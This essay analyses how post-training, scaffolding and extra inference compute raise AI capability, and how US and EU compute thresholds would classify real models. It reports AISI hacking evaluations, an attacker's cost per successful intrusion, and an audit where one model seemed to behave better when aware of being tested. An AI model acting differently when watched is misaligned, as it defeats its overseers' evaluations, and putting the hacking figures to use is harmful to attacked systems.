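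Even a gain of 45,000 is hard to believe. On Lifland and colleagues' scale, a gain of about 10,000 would make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which they think no enhancement could realistically do. Their trend also combines the effects of better techniques and heavier use of inference compute. They warned readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously and recommended experiments that measure performance directly on one base model.

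### What better scaffolding adds

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment of this kind with GPT-4. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a research question, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. With a basic scaffold, the base model succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's post-trained version, released in June 2023, succeeded 30% of the time with the same scaffold. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a reward model. The reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

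OpenAI's post-training mattered about three times as much as METR's work on top of it, which gives some support to a rule based on training. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, lacked full access to the weights, and left many known techniques untried. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a poor scaffold can hide ability that a model already has.

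Companies have since put much more work into scaffolding. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own, simpler ones. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code, which came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. With OpenAI's GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

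*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports that changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed altered the pass rate by only 0 to 8 percentage points. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A better scaffold might therefore barely raise a model's score but make the model much cheaper to use.

Some evidence points the other way. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compared pairs of results on public leaderboards and found that scaffolds built for a particular test beat general ones in 34 of 36 cases, mostly by 20 to 50 points. But some of the general "scaffolds" were just direct prompting, and a model that can't run code is at a disadvantage on a programming test. METR's plain loop already let the model act and see the results. The two findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from having a working scaffold at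 all, and refining it further adds less.

### What longer runs add

Inference compute has had larger effects in recent tests, at least on some tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with a simple scaffold. They raised the token limits, summarised earlier work when the text grew too long, and let a model submit up to 999 answers. Their table of gains compares results at each test's usual token limit, or the top of the usual range, with results at the highest limit they tried.

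| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Highest limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
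| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The average score reached 62.5% on FrontierMath and 41.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. The small gains in software are not very informative, because the usual limits were already high and the researchers at most doubled them. But raising the limit more than 600-fold on HealthBench had almost no effect. Extra computation seems to help most when a model can search for a solution and check its own work.

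McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. This overstates what a user without an answer key would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it.

The effect is especially strong in cybersecurity, where a program can often check immediately whether an attack has worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

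AISI also built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get these gains. Performance also improved with newer models. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

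AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how the token limit affects models' time horizon on shorter hacking tasks, measured at an 80% success rate. For the most capable models, the time horizon rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

Some of that increase comes from removing an artificial limit. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks require more computation, much as they take a person more hours. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore ends many long tasks before the model has had a fair chance to finish them. Raising the limit reveals what the model could already do, which is important for an evaluator but different from making the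 model better at a task it had time to finish.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Making several separate attempts is one method that has become less useful. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens among ten short attempts, newer models tended to gain less from the split than older ones on all five tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

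Newer models benefit more from long attempts. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving when allowed longer attempts. In AISI's hacking tests, newer models also gained more from extra tokens. METR (2026) likewise sees some reason to think that new models matter most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. A test with a low limit on tokens or spending can therefore understate the difference between a new model and its predecessor.

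Gains from inference also multiply gains from training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied Davidson and colleagues' calculation to OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On mathematics and science tests, each model's improvement over its likely predecessor was equivalent to using roughly ten times as much pretraining compute, though the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times. For Claude, training and longer reasoning each contributed about a threefold gain, which together make roughly tenfold. Claude wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasoned at length.

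These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI had few models to compare and had to guess which earlier model each one was built on. It estimated that the extra training compute was most likely under 20%. RL trained these models to do the step-by-step reasoning that users once elicited with chain-of-thought prompts, and to do it better, so those prompts may now add little. A spending trigger could at best detect this training, but it would not measure how much a user can gain by paying for more reasoning.

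### One-off improvements and computation paid for on each task

Once somebody publishes a better prompt or scaffold, every user of the model can copy it at almost no cost, and it may work on later models too. If it makes a dangerous task possible, it does so for all users at once, including people running open-weight models without supervision.

Extra inference compute costs money on every task, so its effect on risk depends on who is willing to pay and how often. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that someone who steals a model's weights would still have to pay for inference. Some techniques are free to copy but also need extra inference compute. The LATS software, for example, uses about 80 times as much computation on each problem.

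AISI's average cost of $10 a run would hardly deter someone attacking a single valuable target. It matters more to a criminal with little money who tries thousands of targets and needs only a few successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that the useful measure in such cases is the expected cost per success.

Suppose a model breaks into 5% of targets with 2 million tokens each and 30% with 50 million, and that a million tokens cost 20 cents. A short run then costs 40 cents and a long one $10, so each success costs an average of $8 with short runs and about $33 with long ones. An attacker with many interchangeable targets would choose short runs. Long runs would matter to someone who needs to get into one particular system, or who faces a task that short runs never solve. Falling token prices would make both cheaper without any change to the model.

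These experiments use little computation compared with training. If a model with 100 billion active parameters processes 50 million tokens, the usual formula gives 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷, or 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about as much as the s1 fine-tuning run used, and a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its normal inference compute might then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷. Its training compute would be below the European threshold, but it would perform like models well above the American thresholds on tasks where someone pays for the extra inference. Ord adds that many methods stop helping long before inference compute is scaled up that far, and HealthBench shows that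 they hardly help on some tasks.

A developer can train a new model on the results of long runs, and so turn computation paid for on each task into a one-off improvement. This would count as post-training, although the training might cost far less than the runs.

### Allowing for gains found after a test

Evaluators account for later improvements partly by trying to find them in advance. In its guidelines, METR (2024) says that a test score should represent what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement, because users may fine-tune it or prompt it differently. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain severe risks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged it to be the kind of incremental improvement the earlier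 conclusion had allowed for.

AISI now tests the most capable models at several token limits, including very high ones for the hardest tasks, and is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons because, without it, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The time horizons it publishes using that limit therefore understate what the models can do.

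Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model becomes capable enough to cause concern. They cite the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. The right size for a buffer depends on how quickly people will find new techniques. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues ranges from fourfold to fortyfold a year, which is too wide to help a developer much in choosing one.

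## Comparisons of released models built on similar base models

The experiments so far used small models, narrow tests or changes made after training had ended. With the largest commercial models, outsiders could rarely tell how much of an improvement came from post-training, because developers kept the quality of their base models secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of that quality for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures for Claude on 4 December. Together, the two sets of figures allow a rough natural experiment. If two base models are about equally good and one of the finished models is far more capable, most of the difference probably comes from what the developer did after pretraining.

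### Pretraining loss and the capability index

Both companies published pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The loss is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, the loss is the average of 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, or 1.07. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%.

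Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On that view, the predictor's quality is the main thing to watch. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on RL, because it describes the raw pretrained model. Loss is therefore an incomplete guide to a finished product, but it is a useful control when studying what post-training added.

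The two companies' figures are on different scales because OpenAI uses a fixed set of code from its own codebase, while Anthropic uses different data and units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that one can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

To measure the finished models, Kaplan uses Anthropic's version of a capability index. The original, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. In its usual form, the method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The predicted score is:

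score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 127 should score about 21% on it, and a model with an ability of 149 about 71%. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 100 and the same steepness, they should score 94% and 99%, so that benchmark hardly separates them. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the fit does not require results for every model on every benchmark. This lets the index span years in which older benchmarks became too easy.

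Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A companion summary, *Epoch AI*, explains that the internal and public data overlap little, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The scores are also estimates, and on the public index Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4.

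Equal differences in index points are not necessarily equal differences in ability. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the size of the intervals depends on the statistical model's assumptions. The index can rank models fairly well, but a claim that one change "added twice as much capability" as another depends partly on the choice of scale.

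### Equal loss, unequal scores

The fullest account of Kaplan's figures outside his own post is the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The most telling cases date from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
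| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o. In the invented example above, a gap of that size raises the share of a hard benchmark that a model solves from a fifth to nearly three-quarters.

GPT-4.5 shows how much OpenAI gained from a better base model without training it to reason at length. Its loss is clearly lower than GPT-4o's and it scores 10 points higher, but it scores 12 points lower than o3, even though o3's base model was worse. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum. Kaplan attributes the gains at constant loss to large-scale RL. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is a little more cautious, crediting RL with much of the gain between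 GPT-4o and o3.

The caution is justified because o1 and o3 also use more inference compute than GPT-4o. They write out long chains of thought before answering, whereas GPT-4o answers immediately. The 22 points therefore reflect both the training and the extra computation on every question.

Comparing Claude models helps a little in separating the effects of training and longer reasoning. Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor its update, widely called 3.6, reasoned at length before answering, and the update gained 2.9 points. That gain is small enough to be partly noise, if Anthropic's scores are about as uncertain as Epoch AI's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, gained another 7.6 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training and longer reasoning each gave Claude 3.7 about a threefold compute-equivalent gain. If index points rise with the logarithm of compute, roughly half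 of the 7.6 points came from longer reasoning, though this is only a rough guess.

Two models with equal loss may still have different base models. Two base models could predict OpenAI's code equally well but differ in how well they handle chemistry or law. The small difference in loss between o3 and GPT-4o, 0.002, could come from measurement error or some further pretraining. Still, a difference between base models that loss doesn't reveal would have to be very large to explain a 22-point gain, since GPT-4.5's visible improvement in loss came with a gain of only 10 points.

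Anthropic has also published nearly the reverse comparison, in which base models of different strength entered post-training together. From smallest to largest, the resulting models were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. An automated audit scored them for misaligned behaviour. According to 机器之心, the scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better, so the models with stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. If the pattern is real, the effect of a round of post-training on risk depends on the base model, much as its effect on skill did in the chess experiments.

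### A changing share of progress

OpenAI's loss curve for 2026 suggests that pretraining still matters, although the cases from 2024 and 2025 might give the opposite impression. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate would have taken more than five years at the earlier one. The fit excludes an unreleased model from November, which has an even lower loss of 0.732.

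Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the multiple as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. Either way, most of the improvement in OpenAI's base models since 2022 happened within one year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

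The capability indexes did not also speed up in 2026. METR finds no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in its own. Kaplan's figures show no speedup for OpenAI's models either. The score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points (2 a month) over the roughly 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. It rose by 27.4 points (1.4 a month) over the roughly 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while loss fell by 0.141.

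METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well their base model predicts text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to reason. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes, and the balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indexes, so the indexes reflect both kinds. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports.

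Converting loss into index points and crediting post-training with the rest of the gain is unreliable, because the number of points per unit of loss is not stable. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to Astra should have added about 50 points by itself. The actual gain was 27.4, so post-training would have contributed about minus 23 points. More plausibly, a given drop in loss adds fewer points to a model that already reasons well, or equal steps on the index and the loss scale don't represent equal improvements at every level.

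Anthropic's 2026 models show similar irregularities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher than the internal model from August, although their losses are nearly equal. Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, also with hardly any difference in loss. Both gains are what one would expect from modest improvements in post-training, and much smaller than the jump from GPT-4o to o1. From August to November, however, the internal models gained 10.5 points while their loss fell by 0.013, so base models and scores improved together.

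gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the timing that does not require a general acceleration in AI. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem around March 2026, when it benefited all at once from two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. If so, post-training accounted for nearly all of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 partly because its pretraining had stalled.

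Anthropic's curve fits that account fairly well, since its loss kept falling when OpenAI's was flat. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. On the points 机器之心 lists, the loss fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and about twice as fast from then until the unreleased November model.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and RL, though OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until that September. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the trend down by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress had a similar doubling in late 2025.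 Large-scale RL for reasoning could explain both accelerations, if Anthropic adopted it later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research.

If nostalgebraist is right, a developer makes a burst of progress when it adopts a new kind of post-training, and the timing differs between companies. A regulator that based a spending threshold on OpenAI's experience in 2024 would have been relying on an unusual period.

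Open-weight models allow a more systematic estimate, because anyone can measure their loss on the same text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He computed each base model's loss on text written after all the models' training data ended. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date:

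index score = constant + b × loss + 6.9 × years

If two models are released a year apart and have equally good base models, the formula predicts that the newer one will score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That difference is 52% (interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

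About half of the progress in open-weight models therefore came from sources that base-model loss does not capture. This is the best available estimate, and it lies between what OpenAI's experience suggests for 2024, when it relied almost entirely on post-training, and for 2026, when pretraining gains resumed. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to closed models. Release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over time, including better RL methods, better training data and longer reasoning, so it does not show whether developers spent more on post-training each year.

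### How reliable the loss figures are

Some doubts about OpenAI's curve concern the company's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on the concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. Suppose a passage had 250 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss was 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 225 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage exactly as well has a loss of 1.00 per token, so it looks worse.

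An uncorrected change of this kind could hide a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would weaken Mowshowitz's claim that OpenAI's base models barely improved from 2023 to 2025. It would affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 much less, since all three came after the change. Ivanov avoided the problem by normalising his losses so that they do not depend on the tokenizer.

OpenAI also admits that it tested its models on a small amount of text. Chance can move an average taken over so little text, so a difference as small as 0.002 means little. This hardly matters for the cases in Kaplan's table, because the argument requires only that the losses be close together. The 2026 decline is also far larger than 0.002, although noise in a few points could shift the date of the break and the slope of each line.

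Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss on it might fall without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Ivanov checked by computing open-weight models' loss on three mixtures of text: web, code and miscellaneous. The losses were closely correlated, and the choice of mixture made little difference to his result. This eases the concern about code in general, but each mixture combined three data sets, and the individual data sets did not always agree so well. The finding may therefore not extend to OpenAI's test text, which comes from a single company's codebase.

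Loss can also differ for reasons that have no effect on the finished product. Kaplan's examples include how a developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of pretraining and whether it uses training objectives in addition to next-token prediction. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other model. Nobody suggests that OpenAI's models differ this much, but the last few thousandths of a difference in loss may reflect training habits more than ability.

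Scores on the index can rise faster than models' usefulness, because developers choose what to train on partly with benchmarks in mind. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain why Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024. RL works best on tasks with checkable answers, and benchmarks consist largely of such tasks, so the index may overstate how much RL improved general ability. In Kaplan's data, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

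### What the post-training cost

These figures show that post-training, together with the longer reasoning it makes possible, can add as much capability as a new generation of base models. They do not include the cost of post-training, which is the only thing a spending trigger would measure.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come closest to a comparison that a regulator could use. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch's explanation was that returns to post-training were high at the time, so extending the post-training of a smaller model was more attractive than pretraining another very large one. The loss curve is consistent with this, since GPT-5.2, a later model in the GPT-5 series, had a loss close to GPT-4's and so a weaker base than GPT-4.5. Ranking the two models' capability by total training compute would put them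 in the wrong order, while using post-training compute alone would probably put them in the right one. This is one of the better arguments for looking at post-training separately. But OpenAI has not published the total training compute for either model, so the comparison relies on an outside estimate.

For other models, the known shares vary enormously:

| Model | Post-training compute as a share of pretraining | Source of the figure | Gain over a comparable model |
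|---|---|---|---|
| Typical models when the EU drafted its AI Act | About 1 to 11% | Epoch AI's estimate | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 0.2% | DeepSeek | Serves as the comparison for R1 |
| o1 (2024) | 1 to 30% | Range that Epoch AI assumed | 15.5 index points over GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 5% | DeepSeek | AIME score of 79.8%, against 39.2% for V3 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100% | Chart from xAI | Unknown |
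| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Over 10% | DeepSeek | Unknown |

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of total training compute at the time of the AI Act. It adds that distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning have since become much more important, and that regulatory frameworks often leave them out.

The estimates suggest that post-training's share of compute has grown over time, but they measure different things. DeepSeek's figures for V3 and R1 are in chip-hours, its figure for V3.2 is a share of cost, and Epoch AI's estimates are in FLOP. If chips work half as efficiently in RL as in pretraining, an RL run that uses 10% as many chip-hours as pretraining uses only 5% as many FLOP. None of the shares for individual models fully accounts for experiments.

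There is even less public information about post-training spending on the newest models. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but that upper limit doesn't show how much of the compute went to post-training. Outsiders therefore know the loss and index scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra more precisely than they know how much was spent on post-training either model.

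Only DeepSeek-R1 has both a disclosed amount of post-training compute and a measured gain over a model built on the same base. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 lists about 5,000 chip-hours of post-training for the chat model. R1 took about 147,000, or 29 times as many, including the experimental R1-Zero and data preparation. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME but improved far less on software repair. R1 also used a different training method and different data, and it gives much longer answers, so using 29 times as much compute for V3's original post-training might have produced a far smaller gain.

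o1 gained 15.5 index points, but the amount of compute used in its post-training is unknown. If it was 1% of the base model's pretraining compute, each percentage point brought 15.5 index points, and o1 would have fallen far below a threshold set at 5%. If it was 30%, each percentage point brought about half an index point, and o1 would have been far above the threshold. The step from o1 to o3 added 6.5 points and, in Ord's example, took ten times as much RL compute. On those assumptions, the step to o1 gave more than twice the gain with less compute. That fits the diminishing returns in OpenAI's own charts, but improvements in method between the two models could have made o3's additional compute look more productive than it was.

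Comparisons among released models also tend to favor runs that worked, because a company that spends heavily on an RL run and gets little from it will probably not publish the result or give it a new model number. This makes spending look like a better predictor of capability than it is. The published cases also come from people arguing for particular policies. Pachocki wants loss to inform shared safety standards, while Kaplan picked the OpenAI models that most clearly show what a limit based on loss would miss.

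If researchers knew the post-training compute of each of the 19 models, they could add it to Ivanov's regression alongside loss and release date. This could help estimate how much of the 6.9 points a year is associated with higher spending and how much comes from better methods at the same cost, though the two would still be hard to separate with only 19 models and budgets that mostly rise over time. It would help most if developers published the cost of several post-training runs on one base model, including failed runs.

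## How existing legal lines classify real models

Checking a legal threshold against a real model requires the compute used for the starting model, the compute used for post-training, and some measure of how much the model improved. All three are public or can be estimated for a handful of models. The rules compared here are SB 1047's fine-tuning clause, the European one-third ratio, and SB 53's cumulative threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 1047 never took effect and the other two are newer than some of the models, so the comparison treats each rule as if it had been in force when the model came out.

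A rule scores a hit when it marks a model that is much more capable than the one it was built from, a miss when it leaves such a model unmarked, and a false alarm when it marks a model that barely improved. These labels concern only capability, so a miss may be harmless if the model could never do much damage.

### Large gains below every threshold

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report. Pretraining therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, FLOP. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on R1, roughly 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for V3. If a dollar bought as many FLOP in RL as in pretraining, R1's post-training used about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because RL uses chips less efficiently.

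R1 falls short of all three thresholds by very different margins:

- SB 1047 required about 175 times as many FLOP and 34 times as much money. The clause also applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and V3 was about 30 times too small to be one.
- One-third of V3's pretraining compute is 1.1 × 10¹⁸ million FLOP, or 1.1 × 10²⁴, about six times what R1 used.
- The combined total for V3 and R1 is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twenty-ninth of SB 53's threshold.

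The European ratio would not have applied to R1 anyway, because DeepSeek was modifying its own model. But DeepSeek had published V3's weights, so an outsider with the same method could have done the same training and still fallen below the ratio.

The margin for s1 is far larger. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. For s1, the European threshold is one-third of that, about 100,000 times the 10¹⁹ FLOP of its fine-tuning run. Repeating that 26-minute run enough times to reach the threshold would cost nearly $2 million.

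VibeThinker-1.5B comes closer to the required ratio because its base model is so small. Its 3,900 chip-hours of post-training used at most 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at the usual speed. Pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so post-training added at most about 3.5%, roughly a tenth of the required ratio.

Lowering the European ratio to 5% would only just cover an outsider's version of R1, and it would cover neither of the other two. For a base model the size of Qwen2.5-32B, 5% is about $300,000, which a company might well spend on a customer-service model with no worrying new abilities.

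### Composer 2

Composer 2 is a programming model from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reportedly said that most of the compute used to train the finished model came from Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used more compute than Moonshot did, and its modification was more than three times the European threshold ratio.

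This result does not require Moonshot's exact total. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens in all, so an outsider can estimate its training compute at 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Commission rejected that estimate and used the lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, Cursor's compute would still be far above it.

By contrast, neither Californian rule would have covered Cursor's model. Cursor's share of the compute, more than 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have cost over $10 million at the prices used here, enough to meet SB 1047's dollar condition. But Kimi K2.5 was too small to be a covered model, so the clause could not have applied however much Cursor spent. To reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ total FLOP, Cursor would have had to add about 16 times Moonshot's compute.

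The European one-third threshold is only indicative, so a model's classification may not follow from the ratio alone. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also don't settle whether several smaller modifications count together. A company that updates its model every few months could stay below one-third each time but exceed it in total, so Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case the Commission adds the modifications together.

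Whether Composer 2 is a hit depends on how much better it is than Kimi K2.5. Cursor aimed its training at software work, so the improvement is likely to be much narrower than one would expect from the ratio. But programming skill carries over to hacking, so an authority might reasonably want to know when a model gets much better at programming.

### o1 and Grok 4

OpenAI and xAI have not published enough to settle how the rules would classify their reasoning models, but the known ranges rule out some classifications. Epoch AI puts o1's post-training at 1 to 30% of the base model's compute, which is below the European threshold of one-third. That threshold also does not cover changes OpenAI makes to its own models.

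SB 1047 would have marked o1 only if GPT-4o, its likely base, was itself a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If post-training used 30% as much compute as the base model, a base model of just over 10²⁶ FLOP would have met both conditions. If it used 1%, the base model would have needed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. SB 53 counts base training and post-training together, so it could have marked o1 with a smaller base model, of about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% or 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 1%.

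Grok 4 is the model that a spending trigger would most likely have marked, since its RL apparently used about as much compute as its pretraining. If pretraining took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the RL was at least three times SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold. Half as much pretraining would have been enough to pass SB 53's threshold, which counts pretraining and RL compute together. The RL was also about three times the European ratio for modified models, but that ratio applies only when another company modifies the model, and xAI did the RL itself.

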